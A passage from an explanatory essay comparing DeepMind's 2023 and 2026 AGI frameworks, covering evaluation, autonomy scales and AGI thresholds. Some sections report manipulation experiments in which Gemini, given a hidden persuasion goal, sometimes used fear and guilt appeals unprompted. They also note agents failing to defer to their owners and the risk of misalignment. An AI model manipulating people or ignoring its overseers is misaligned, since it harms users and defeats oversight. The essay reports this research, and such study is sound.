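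They are less consistent about reasoning. They write that, typically, "automatic pattern matching would not be considered reasoning". Suppose two systems solve the same 90 of 100 logic puzzles, one by working through the premises and the other by matching each puzzle to a familiar pattern. Testers who saw only the answers would score both the same, but by this remark only the first system would be reasoning, even though the two differ only in mechanism.

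Burnell and colleagues may mean only that pattern matching fails on unfamiliar problems, a risk that Prunty and colleagues illustrate with theory-of-mind tests. Testers could check this with new puzzles, without looking inside the system. But if a pattern matcher also solved the new puzzles, Burnell and colleagues would have to give up either their remark about pattern matching or their principle.

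Thought generation is the hardest ability to reconcile with the principle because it is internal by definition. Burnell and colleagues include it because thinking helps both people and AI systems. That is a reason to build systems that think before they answer, but it doesn't justify requiring thoughts from a system that can solve the same problems without them. Such a system would lack one of the listed abilities even though it could do everything the ability is for.

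The objection therefore holds for a few entries, but not for the whole taxonomy. It is a bigger problem for diagnosing a system's weaknesses. A low score for planning would show that a system plans badly, but not that it has a separate planning mechanism to fix. To find the cause, developers might have to study the mechanisms the framework leaves aside.

Burnell and colleagues concede that some parts of human thinking probably won't matter for AI, but they also hold that a weakness in any faculty makes a system less general than a person. These views fit together awkwardly, because if one of the faculties turned out to be irrelevant to machines, a low score on it would still count against a system.

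Another group has tried to rely less on the structure of the human mind. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) argue that concepts such as processing speed and working memory, which DeepMind includes among the executive functions, are "not very insightful for AI systems". In a revised version published in *Nature* in 2026 under the same title, they treat two abilities as distinct if many tasks could conceivably require a high level of one but not the other, even if the two go together in people or in current AI systems. They don't assume that people and machines share a common structure.

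This test is about tasks, so it fits the capabilities principle better than evidence from human brains does. But Zhou and colleagues also require every ability on their list to be understandable to people, so human concepts still limit what they can include. Burnell and colleagues thank José Hernández-Orallo and Lucy Cheke, two of Zhou's co-authors on the *Nature* paper, for feedback on the DeepMind framework.

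### From realistic tasks to isolated abilities

Morris and colleagues wanted AGI benchmarks to have high ecological validity, meaning that they closely resemble real tasks people value. They counted social and artistic value as well as economic value. They were willing to give up traditional AI metrics that are easy to automate if those metrics missed the skills people care about. They approved of the spirit of Gary Marcus's proposed tests, which include understanding a novel and writing a 10,000-line program without bugs.

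Burnell and colleagues instead ask for tasks that isolate each faculty. Organizing a wedding is a realistic test of planning, but a system could fail by forgetting a guest's allergy or misreading an email from the caterer. A puzzle about ordering coloured blocks in as few moves as possible is closer to a test of planning alone, but has little practical use. Isolated tasks make it easier to find out why a system fails, though realistic ones are better for judging whether it is useful.

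Burnell and colleagues say that cognitive tests complement end-to-end evaluations, in which a system carries out a whole piece of work, but cannot replace them. They call it "absolutely critical" to test a system on the important workflows in the setting where it will be used. In their view, cognitive tests help explain failures and guide improvements, while end-to-end evaluations help people decide whether to deploy a system and predict its economic effects.

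This is a good answer to the charge that they have forgotten about real work, but it moves most of the realism out of the measurement of AGI and into separate tests. The 2023 principle was about the tasks that determine whether a system is an AGI. Under the 2026 protocol, a system could have an excellent cognitive profile and still do badly at whole jobs, and the profile wouldn't show this.

Isolating an ability is also difficult. Zhou and colleagues examined whether 20 benchmarks each covered a wide range of difficulty in the abilities they were meant to test while requiring little of any others. None did well on both counts. A set of civil service exam questions was supposed to test logical reasoning, but its difficulty varied more with how much knowledge of applied and social sciences the questions required. MedCalcBench, a test of medical calculation, partly measured whether a model could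 attend to all the information it was given. The researchers found very few questions that required only one ability.

DeepMind's purpose-built tests might do better, but Zhou and colleagues' method also offers a way around the problem. They rate how much of each ability a question requires. To estimate one ability at a given level of difficulty, they use only questions that don't require a higher level of any other ability. Testers could do the same with realistic tasks if they had enough of them.

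### Do ability scores predict success?

Burnell and colleagues had only theoretical reasons to expect each faculty to matter for real work. Zhou and colleagues provide some of the most direct evidence so far that cognitive requirements can predict whether an AI system will succeed.

They wrote scoring guides for 18 scales. Eleven measure general abilities, such as logical reasoning and attention, and five measure areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how much material it contains, which can make it harder without requiring more ability. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, used these guides to rate 16,108 questions from the 20 benchmarks. The ratings run from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. As a rule of thumb, one person in 100 can answer a question at level 3, and one in 10,000 can answer a question at level 5. Five of the researchers rated a sample of 900 questions,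 and their agreed ratings were close to GPT-4o's.

The researchers then gave the questions to 15 language models. They define a model's ability on a scale as the level at which it has a 50% chance of success. A DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters, for example, had an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. A typical question in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is at levels 2 and 1 on those scales, and the model got 90.5% of the set right. It got only 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard, where some of the demands reach 4 or 5. Either score alone would give a misleading picture of the model's mathematical reasoning, which each set is meant to test.

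Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical predictor of each model's success on individual questions, using the questions' ratings and the model's record of right and wrong answers. They measured the predictors by AUROC, the chance that a predictor rates a randomly chosen success as more likely to succeed than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. The average AUROC was 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for unseen tasks, and 0.75 for new benchmarks.

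For comparison, they trained a language model to make the same predictions directly from the text of each question. It also scored 0.84 on familiar tasks, but fell to 0.79 on new tasks and did much worse on new benchmarks. The ratings therefore seem to capture something about difficulty that carries over across kinds of questions.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the study for general readers, says the method predicted performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. This figure may be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks, but AUROC isn't the percentage of correct predictions. Zhou and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.85 for GPT-4o on new tasks.

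These results support DeepMind's approach only in part. The predictors worked because the researchers had rated what each question required, and a cognitive profile doesn't include those ratings. It might show that a system is at the 60th percentile for planning, but not how hard the planning in a particular job is. To make predictions, DeepMind would also need to rate what each job requires.

Some of the predictive power also came from features other than ability, such as how unusual a question was and how easy it was to guess. Zhou and colleagues found that six of their 19 measures predicted success about as well as the full set. A profile with ten faculties might therefore contain more detail than prediction needs, though the detail could still help explain failures. All the questions were in text and had definite right answers, unlike much of the work people do.

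Prunty and colleagues tried to connect abilities to jobs. They asked 410 employees in six areas of work to name the five most important activities in their role. For each activity, the employees picked the five mental abilities that mattered most and divided 100 points among them. The researchers estimated the abilities of six Google and OpenAI models from 19,535 benchmark questions, then used the employees' points as weights to calculate how well each model suited each activity.

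Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in all 18 activities, and the rest of the ranking changed little from one activity to the next, so the detailed profiles added little to an overall ranking for choosing among these six models. The profiles were more useful for showing that the models generally shared strengths in factual knowledge, language and social cognition, and a weakness in reasoning about objects and actions.

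The suitability scores compare models but don't give the chance that a model will succeed, and Prunty and colleagues haven't yet checked the scores against results from real workplaces. They also tested the models without extra tools. A tool that tracks hidden objects could make up for a model's weakness at tracking them, which is a reason to test whole systems, as DeepMind proposes.

Their study also raises a problem for one of DeepMind's faculties. Two AI models rated how much of each ability the benchmark questions required, but they hardly agreed about attention and inhibitory control, which the study treated as a single ability. The researchers had to leave that ability out. Zhou and colleagues got good agreement on their own attention scale, so the cause may be the definition or the decision to combine attention with inhibitory control.

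Other researchers are trying to predict whether AI agents will succeed at tasks with many steps. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) adapts item response theory to coding agents. It estimates the chance of success from features of the task, the language model and its harness, so it can predict results for an agent or task with no previous record. *PACE* (2026) argues that cheaper tests should predict success on SWE-Bench, a test of fixing real software problems, because they already measure planning, writing code and checking it. These software tasks are closer to real work than exam questions are, but they provide little evidence about whether a social cognition score would predict how well a system handles an upset customer.

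### Physical tasks

Morris and colleagues thought that physical skills would make a system more general, but they did not require them for AGI. They noted that AI's physical abilities lagged behind its other abilities, and that most definitions of AGI were about non-physical tasks. One exception was Marcus's proposal that an AGI should be able to work as a competent cook in any kitchen, which would require a robot. They left open the possibility that a system would need experience of the physical world to learn some cognitive tasks, which would make a body part of one route to AGI but not part of the definition.

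Burnell and colleagues list motor control, the ability to control a body or a robot's moving parts, under the faculty of generation, alongside computer control and tool use. They don't say whether a system without a body can skip it, and their exception for missing senses doesn't cover kinds of output.

The effect on a chatbot's score would depend on the weights. Suppose testers gave equal weight to the four kinds of output in the taxonomy (text, audio, actions and thoughts) and to the three kinds of action. Motor control would then make up one-twelfth of the generation score:

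1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12

A chatbot could score zero on motor control and still beat the median person on generation if it wrote and spoke well enough. If testers treated motor control as essential, that zero would be a serious weakness, and the 2026 framework would require a robot body, which the 2023 principles did not.

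## Autonomy, behaviour and risk

How good an AI system is and how much people let it do on its own are separate matters. Morris and colleagues gave autonomy its own scale in 2023, with six levels named after the part AI plays in a task:

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Examples | Likely once AI reaches | Risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | A person does everything | Sketching with a pencil; typing in a text editor | No AI needed | Those that exist already |
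| 1: Tool | A person controls the task and AI automates routine parts | Checking grammar; translating a sign with an app | Competent Narrow AI | Loss of skills; disruption of established industries |
| 2: Consultant | AI does substantial work, but only when a person calls on it | Summarizing documents; generating code | Expert Narrow AI or Emerging AGI | Too much trust; radicalization; targeted manipulation |
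| 3: Collaborator | A person and AI work as equals and agree on goals and tasks | Training with a chess program; chatting with AI characters | Expert Narrow AI or Competent AGI | Treating AI as a person; rapid social change |
| 4: Expert | AI leads, and a person gives guidance or does sub-tasks | Using AI for scientific discovery, such as protein folding | Expert AGI | Mass job losses; widespread listlessness; a decline in people's sense of being exceptional |
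| 5: Agent | AI works fully autonomously | Autonomous personal assistants | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence | Misalignment (AI pursuing the wrong goals); concentration of power |

On the 2023 autonomy scale, "Expert" means that the AI leads the work, while on the 2023 performance scale it means that the AI outscores 90% of skilled adults.

Morris and colleagues say that progress in capability "unlocks" a level of autonomy, meaning that people could then successfully work with AI at that level. They also give lower thresholds at which some levels are possible but not yet likely. For example, collaboration is possible with an Emerging AGI and likely with a Competent one. These thresholds are predictions, not based on experiments. They tend to be lower for general systems than for narrow ones, because general systems do some tasks better than others and people can give them more freedom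 on the tasks they do best.

### Why a capable system might get little autonomy

The main claim behind the scale is that capability makes a level of autonomy possible but doesn't determine it. Designers and users still have to choose a level, and the best one may be well below the maximum. Morris and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars. Even when cars can drive themselves anywhere, people will have reasons to drive: to teach a learner, to take a driving test, for pleasure, or because bad weather has stopped the sensors from working.

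They apply the same reasoning to AGI. A developer might build an AGI and decide not to let it act autonomously, or allow it more autonomy in some settings than in others. A hospital could let a system book appointments by itself but only suggest diagnoses, even if it were better at diagnosis than at booking.

The risks depend on a system's autonomy as well as its performance. A regulator who knew only that a system was an Expert AGI couldn't tell whether to worry more about people trusting its advice too much or about nobody checking its actions.

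### What the 2026 paper offers instead

Burnell and colleagues devote a paragraph to propensities, the things a system tends to do, as distinct from what it can do. They ask how willing a system is to take risks, how well it is aligned with human values, how it usually solves problems, and how it deals with people. They expect propensities to have a large effect on safety and reliability, and call them "a critical area of study" for decisions about deployment and governance. They put a full account outside the scope of their paper, which has no scale of autonomy and no table linking capabilities to risks.

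Under metacognition, the 2026 framework includes a system's knowledge of its own behavioural patterns. This comes close to assessing how a system tends to behave, but it concerns only whether the system understands its tendencies, so a reckless system that knew it was reckless would do well.

Current models may do badly on such a test. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) turned statements from personality questionnaires into about 2,300 situations in which a user asks for advice. They compared what 25 language models said about themselves with what the models recommended. Models often endorsed thinking before acting and then recommended the impulsive choice, so asking a system how it behaves is a poor substitute for observing what it does.

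### Using a profile to decide on autonomy

A cognitive profile could still help someone decide how much autonomy to give a system. Morris and colleagues suggest that the collaborator, expert and agent levels may work well only if the AI knows when to ask for help, understands what people are thinking, and has social and emotional skills. The 2026 taxonomy covers most of this under metacognition and social cognition.

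Suppose a company wants to automate a job with 20 steps and has two systems to choose from. System A is an excellent planner and makes a mistake on only 5% of steps, but it notices just 30% of its mistakes. System B makes a mistake on 8% of steps and notices 90% of them. Each system corrects every mistake it notices, and mistakes on different steps are independent. If e is the error rate, d is the share of errors the system notices and n is the number of steps, then:

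P(at least one mistake remains) = 1 - (1 - e(1 - d))^n

The chance of at least one uncaught mistake in 20 steps is 1 - 0.965^20, or about 51%, for System A and 1 - 0.992^20, or about 15%, for System B. System B is therefore much safer to run unsupervised, even though it is the weaker planner. If a person checked every step of System A's work and caught 80% of the remaining mistakes, its figure would fall to about 13%, so System A is well suited to advising a person but not to acting on its own.

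A profile with a separate score for noticing errors would help the company see this problem, but the company couldn't get the error rates for the calculation from the profile's percentiles.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes something like System A in practice. The study's agents could send email, run commands on a computer and manage files, but couldn't reliably recognize when a task was beyond them or when to defer to their owner. This put them at Level 2 on a six-level scale that Mirsky proposed in 2025. Level 3 requires an agent to recognize when a task is beyond it and hand control to a person.

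### What a system tends to do

Even System B, which corrects its errors in tests, might notice a mistake at work and carry on regardless. Its profile wouldn't show this, because the profile records only abilities. Someone deciding whether to let a system spend money or delete files also needs to know how it tends to behave.

Propensities don't fit easily into a profile of percentiles, because a system can have too much or too little of one, whereas a higher score is better for abilities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), which Burnell and colleagues cite on the subject, illustrates this with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The three options are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. An overcautious system takes the $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500, so both miss the best option.

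Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each task an "ideal band" for the propensity, with a lower limit l and an upper limit u:

P(success) = A × 1/(1 + exp(-a(θ - l))) × 1/(1 + exp(-a(u - θ)))

Here θ is the system's propensity, a sets how sharply success falls off outside the band, and A scales the curve so it peaks at 1 in the middle. After an adjustment for narrow bands, the chance of success at either limit is about 50%. If there is no upper limit, the formula reduces to the two-parameter formula that item response theory uses for abilities.

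The researchers also gave 12 language models instructions that pushed them toward or away from four tendencies, including caution and answering questions beyond their knowledge. In most cases, the correlation between the instructions and the measured propensity was at least 0.9. A developer can therefore change a system's propensities by rewriting its instructions, so a result for one version may not hold for the next.

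Adding propensities to abilities slightly improved predictions of whether a model would succeed. The average AUROC rose by 0.019 on benchmarks the predictor hadn't seen, and didn't rise significantly on familiar ones. The benchmarks used exam-style questions, where propensities probably matter less than they would in a week of unsupervised work. The researchers expect a bigger effect in long tasks and social settings, but they haven't tested either.

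Tools for measuring propensities are improving. In October, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) released 28 scoring guides, along with test questions, in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*. DeepMind could use something similar alongside its ten faculties, but it would have to decide how much of each propensity is desirable. Comparison with people can't settle that, since a system that is more cautious than 99% of adults is not obviously better.

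### Deception and persuasion

In "Levels of AGI", Morris and colleagues call it a controversial question whether an AGI benchmark should test dangerous abilities such as deception, persuasion and advanced biochemistry. They lean toward including them because most such skills have good uses as well as bad ones. They would run the tests in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the system can't affect the outside world. They also worry that publishing the tests would help malicious people train systems to be better at these skills.

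Burnell and colleagues list deception and persuasion as social skills, alongside cooperation and negotiation. They note that each "could be considered a harmful capability depending on the context", but give no special rules for testing them. Their general requirement to keep tests private would partly address the concern about publication raised in 2023.

The cognitive framework lists deception as a skill. If testers include it in the score for social cognition, a system that deceives people well scores higher than an otherwise identical system that deceives them badly. This makes sense for a measure of what a system can do, since people can deceive too, but a buyer could mistake a high social cognition score for a sign of good character. Some systems may also refuse to deceive anyone, and a tester who records the refusal as a failure mistakes a propensity for a lack of ability.

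DeepMind has tried to separate the two in its own research. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants discussed a policy, an investment or a health supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of changing their minds. Others read one-sided information cards. In one version of the conversations, the researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In another, they gave it the goal without telling it to manipulate, and instructed it not to deceive.

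In the policy discussions, 30.3% of the model's responses contained manipulative techniques with instructions to use them, and 8.8% did without. Both versions of the model changed people's views more often than the cards did, but they didn't differ significantly from each other on this measure. Counting manipulative responses is therefore a poor way to estimate how persuasive a model is, and a test of persuasive ability wouldn't show how often it manipulates people.

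The experiments also suggest that it would be hard to assign a percentile to a model's skill at persuasion. Results in India usually differed from those in Britain and the United States, so the score would depend on whom the model was trying to persuade. Because Akbulut and colleagues compared the model with cards, their results don't show how many people it would outperform at persuasion. DeepMind's protocol would need human persuaders to attempt the same task.

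### Agents since 2023

In 2023, Morris and colleagues marked autonomous personal assistants, their only example for the top level of autonomy, as "not yet unlocked". People now routinely hand work to AI agents, which can take actions such as running code and sending messages. According to Anthropic, the proportion of projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

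Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It didn't jump when new models came out. Anthropic concludes that capability wasn't the only cause of the rise, and that its models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. This supports the 2023 claim that capability doesn't dictate autonomy, although the evidence comes from one company's product.

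Experienced users also supervised the agent differently. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it 750 times did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. They had stopped checking every action and stepped in when something seemed wrong. Morris and colleagues had allowed for this combination, citing the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's view that high automation and high human control can go together.

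These agents don't necessarily belong at the "Agent" level. Morris and colleagues reserve it for an AI that can stay aligned without continuous oversight and consults people when needed. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which is a good sign, but Anthropic cautions that it may not be stopping at the right moments. An agent that proposes changes and waits for approval is closer to the "Consultant" or "Collaborator" level of the 2023 scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to classify and test agents, notes that most products called agents are not fully autonomous.

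### Later scales of autonomy

Newer proposals make the separation between capability and autonomy sharper. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by what the user does:

1. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help.
2. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent.
3. A consultant gives advice and preferences while the agent leads.
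4. An approver steps in only when the agent is stuck or needs permission for something important.
5. An observer can watch the agent and switch it off, but can't otherwise intervene.

The two scales use "consultant" for opposite roles. Morris and colleagues (2023) apply it to an AI advising a person who is in charge, whereas Feng and colleagues (2025) apply it to a person advising an AI that is in charge, which is closer to the 2023 scale's "Expert" level. At the top level, the 2023 agent consults people when appropriate, while the 2025 agent has no means of doing so.

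Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision. They object that earlier scales, including DeepMind's, associate higher levels of autonomy with powerful capabilities, and argue that a powerful system can be useful at any level. The objection is only partly fair to Morris and colleagues. Their table does suggest such a link, because it pairs each step up in autonomy with more capable AI, but they also said that lower autonomy may be desirable even for an AGI.

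They also propose a test in which an agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a user gives it progressively more help until it succeeds, and the amount of help determines its level. This is more concrete than anything in the 2023 scheme, but it makes the level depend partly on capability again. An agent that isn't good enough to succeed alone could get the same level as one whose designers made it wait for permission.

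In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil (2026) avoid this problem by separately grading what an agent can do (C1 to C5) and what it may do (A1 to A5). The capability grade sets the highest permission level the agent can have. Reviewers then consider the possible harm, whether anyone could undo it and who would be accountable, and lower the permission level until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is still unacceptable at A1, the company has to redesign the system.

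Under this procedure, two equally capable agents can end up with different permissions. An agent that edits code might work under light supervision if a programmer can restore the previous version, while one that controls a chemical plant might need closer supervision because its commands can't be undone. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay at A3 or below, where people still supervise the agent's actions.

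A cognitive profile could help reviewers set the ceiling, but most of what they consider afterwards is about the job and the organization. An AI that recommends trades and one that makes them with millions of dollars might have identical cognitive profiles. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades an agent's power to affect its surroundings separately from its autonomy. The 2026 framework omits such a scale, probably because of its narrower aim more than a lack of awareness, since Iason Gabriel works at Google DeepMind and gave feedback on it.

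## Where AGI begins, and where the systems of 2026 stand

Morris and colleagues came close to saying where AGI begins. They wrote that Competent AGI, which matches the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, best fits many earlier ideas of AGI and might bring rapid social change. But they also called ChatGPT an "Emerging AGI" in 2023, so in their terms a system can be a kind of AGI well before it is Competent. Most people would probably start calling a system simply "AGI" at the Competent level.

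Burnell and colleagues give no score or other rule for declaring a system an AGI. They describe the goal as a system that can exhibit all the cognitive capabilities people have, and say that creating one would be "a philosophical milestone". A tester could use their protocol to rule a system out, since lagging behind people on any of the ten faculties shows that it lacks human generality. Even if a system scored at the 99th percentile on all ten, they would want further scrutiny before anyone drew conclusions.

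This caution makes sense for a test that nobody has run yet. It also means that a complete cognitive profile wouldn't have settled the September 2026 argument over whether GPT-6 Astra was an AGI. The profile would have shown how Astra compared with people, but the two sides could still have disagreed about whether that was enough.

### Legg's Minimal AGI

DeepMind's leaders still describe the future in named stages. In an interview with Hannah Fry, Shane Legg set out three, in order: "minimal AGI", "full AGI" and artificial superintelligence (ASI). According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the entire range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as developing a new scientific theory or composing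 a symphony.

Legg's minimal AGI resembles Competent AGI, but a system could reach one without reaching the other. A minimal AGI presumably wouldn't have to write software, since most people never do, but on the 2023 scale a tester would compare the system's programming with that of people who can program. Minimal AGI may be harder to reach in another way, because a Competent AGI needs to do well on only "most" tasks and could fail a few everyday ones.

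In the interview, Legg put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50% and expected full AGI three to six years after that. On 25 November 2026, the news site Digg reported that he had raised his estimate. He now put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028, then about 13 months away, at more than 50%, with 65% as a provisional figure.

Demis Hassabis, who also co-founded DeepMind, seems to set the bar higher. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reported that Hassabis expected AGI in two to three years and by AGI meant human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. His "Einstein Test" asks whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Almost nobody alive could pass this test, and it is better suited to judging a method of building AI than a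 finished product, since today's chatbots have all read about relativity.

The two forecasts may be years apart, though they sound similar. If minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027, the gap Legg gave in the interview would put full AGI between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033. Hassabis's three-year forecast ends in 2029. So if Hassabis means something like full AGI, he is at least a year more optimistic than Legg, unless Legg has shortened that gap too.

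Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that AI experts, professional-grade forecasters and the public had all expected too little progress, while company leaders had expected slightly too much. When company leaders predicted an event in six months, someone who allowed six to 18 months would have done pretty well. By that rule, minimal AGI could arrive well after Legg's date without his being badly wrong. But a forecast of minimal AGI is harder to score than one of a company's revenue or a benchmark result, because two people could study the same system at the end of 2027 and disagree about whether Legg's prediction had come true.

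### Superintelligence as better than an organization

On the 2023 scale, a Superhuman AGI outperforms every individual person. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets a much higher bar for superintelligence. The paper came out in June, and its current text cites results from the autumn. Its fourteen authors include Legg and Allan Dafoe, who worked on both AGI papers.

They describe AGI as "roughly as intelligent as a single human", meaning it matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. They equate this with Competent AGI, but the 2023 scheme defined that level by the median *skilled* adult, a much higher standard for specialized work such as programming.

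Genewein and colleagues require an ASI to outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. This is a much higher standard than the 2023 scale's. For example, no individual could design a whole airliner alone, so the 2023 scale could count a system as superhuman at this task if it produced a complete but mediocre design. That system would still be far behind an aircraft manufacturer with thousands of engineers, which Genewein and colleagues would want it to beat.

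Genewein and colleagues also had to specify what the experts may use, because people become more capable as their technology improves. A group with enough time could in principle build a superintelligence and have it do the task, and no system could outperform that group. They therefore imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology and learning available in 2010. The ASI has to outperform them reliably in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. With 20,000 experts, the ASI would have to do better in one year than people could with 200,000 years of combined work.

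They also considered calling a system superintelligent if adding a large group of people to it makes virtually no difference to its performance. They decided against this partly because it would set the bar even higher, possibly by a lot. They also thought it could lead people to conclude wrongly that humans would be obsolete, when somebody would still have to direct the system toward results that people find worthwhile.

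The comparison with groups is fairer than it sounds, because an ASI might itself be a group. Genewein and colleagues allow a single ASI to consist of millions of copies of a system working in parallel. Each copy starts with everything the original has learned, and the copies can share new experience far faster than people can teach one another.

A system that matched but did not outperform human experts across a broad range of tasks would fall between their AGI and their ASI, though they say it would arguably be a form of superintelligence too. On the 2023 scale, it would probably be at Level 3 or 4, one or two levels short of superintelligence. What a DeepMind researcher means by "superintelligence" therefore depends on which document the word comes from.

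Genewein and colleagues can afford rough boundaries because they picture intelligence as a continuum. They take the idea from a measure that Legg and Marcus Hutter, another of the paper's authors, published in 2007. It averages an agent's performance over every task that a computer could in principle simulate, and gives simpler tasks more weight:

intelligence = sum over all tasks of 2^(-K) × V

V is the agent's expected score on a task, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task. A task with a three-bit description has a weight of 1/8 and one with a ten-bit description 1/1,024, so the first counts 128 times as much. AIXI, a theoretical agent, gets the highest possible score, but no computer could run it.

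This formula contains no human baseline and no threshold for AGI, so it can't help anyone decide whether a particular model has reached AGI. Genewein and colleagues use it to support their view that the distance between AGI and ASI matters more than the exact position of either. They don't use it to score anything.

| Threshold | Whom the system must match or beat | On which tasks |
|---|---|---|
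| Minimal AGI (Legg) | Most people | The cognitive tasks people typically perform |
| AGI (Genewein and colleagues) | The median person | Most cognitive tasks |
| Competent AGI (2023) | The median skilled adult | Most cognitive tasks |
| Full AGI (Legg) | People at their best | The entire range of human cognition |
| Superhuman AGI (2023) | Every individual | Most cognitive tasks |
| ASI (Genewein and colleagues) | Large, well-coordinated groups of experts | Virtually all human activities |

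Crossing one of these thresholds may also matter less than the attention to dates suggests. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work falls at least fourfold a year:

cost after t years = cost today ÷ 4^t

At that rate, work that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $244,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. Abilities that AI already has could then spread through the economy even if no system became more capable, a prospect they call "cognitive industrialization". They caution that newer models may need much more computing, which would use up part of the saving. They suggest that society may go through a series of transformations rather than a single one when AGI arrives, which fits the 2023 principle that AGI is a path with many stages.

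In November, *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) described for a wider audience four routes from AGI to superintelligence: larger models and more data, new technical paradigms, better coordination among AI agents, and AI that improves AI. The DeepMind Institute, which published the essay on its website, says that its essays reflect their authors' ideas and are not Google's official view. It is sensible to read Legg's three stages the same way, since he described them in an interview, not in a company policy.

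### The Kaggle contest

DeepMind's official effort in 2026 went into making tests. In March, Burnell and colleagues said they were working with academic researchers on private evaluations. Neither their paper nor the blog post announcing it gives a human baseline, profiles a real model or assigns one a level.

Burnell and Kelly's blog post announced the $200,000 contest on Kaggle. Entrants were to design tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions or social cognition, the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing. They could try their tests on a selection of leading models through Kaggle's website. The two best entries in each of the five tracks would win $10,000 each, and the four best overall would win $25,000 each. Entries were open from 17 March to 16 April 2026, with results due on 1 June.

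zxsimon, who won a track prize, explains in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* how he and a partner built Turn Bench, a set of simple games that test executive functions. In the Farm Games, a player collects resources by hand or spends several turns building a farm that will produce them automatically. The goal changes partway through, and a good player notices and changes plan.

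Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, spent five days of game time on a farm that could no longer be finished in time. It wrote that this had been "a critical mistake", but concluded that it had to finish what it had started and kept building. In DeepMind's taxonomy, the model succeeded at metacognition by noticing its error but failed at executive functions by not abandoning the bad plan. A test that scored only what the model wrote about its mistake would not have detected the failure.

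The Battle Games are simplified Pokémon battles in which the player has to discover which creatures beat which. Another model, Qwen3-30B, found an ideal match-up on its third turn but went back to re-check the worse ones. It settled on a choice around turn 13, just as the game reversed the rules. zxsimon suggests that the model had trouble both holding on to what had worked and adapting when it stopped working, so even this small game tests at least two abilities together.

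All five people who tried the Battle Games found them easy. That is useful to know, but it is a long way from a human baseline. If everyone wins, nobody can rank the players, and a model that wins as well could be at almost any percentile. Five people would be too few even if their scores varied. A system at only the 55th percentile would have about a 5% chance of beating all five:

0.55^5 ≈ 0.05

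Testing models was also expensive. A full run covered eight variants with 100 scenarios each, or 800 games, and a game could take more than 20 turns. Each model could therefore need about 16,000 turns, each with paragraphs of reasoning. zxsimon saved money by ending games once the result was almost certain, for example by awarding a win in the Farm Games as soon as a model switched to the right strategy.

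zxsimon is frank about the limits of the result. A model's score depends partly on how well the prompt draws out its abilities, and there is little evidence that doing well in such games means doing well at real work. He thinks that a good test should either closely match the work a model will do or give stable results across many prompts and contexts, and he writes that "Turn Bench achieves neither".

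Performance Golf's *AI Model Wins $25,000 Prize in DeepMind Kaggle Competition* (2026), an AI-written news summary from July, reports that some participants doubted that a winning entry was effective. The summary is poor evidence, since it also calls the winner an AI model, when DeepMind had offered the prizes for designing tests.

### Metacognition and betting

Before turning to executive functions, zxsimon worked on a test of metacognition that avoids asking models how confident they are. A model may have learned to state sensible-looking confidence levels without using them in its decisions. The alternative is to let it bet. If a model wins g dollars for a right answer, loses l for a wrong one and gets nothing for declining, then answering pays on average only when its chance p of being right is high enough:

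p × g > (1 - p) × l, or p > l ÷ (g + l)

If a right answer gains $10 and a wrong one loses $30, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. By varying the stakes, a tester can estimate the model's confidence from whether it answers. This comes closer than a calibration test to measuring the ability that matters at work, which is holding back or asking for help when unsure. The method assumes that the model is indifferent to risk. A cautious model would decline good bets and look less confident than it was, so the test would measure a propensity along with the ability.

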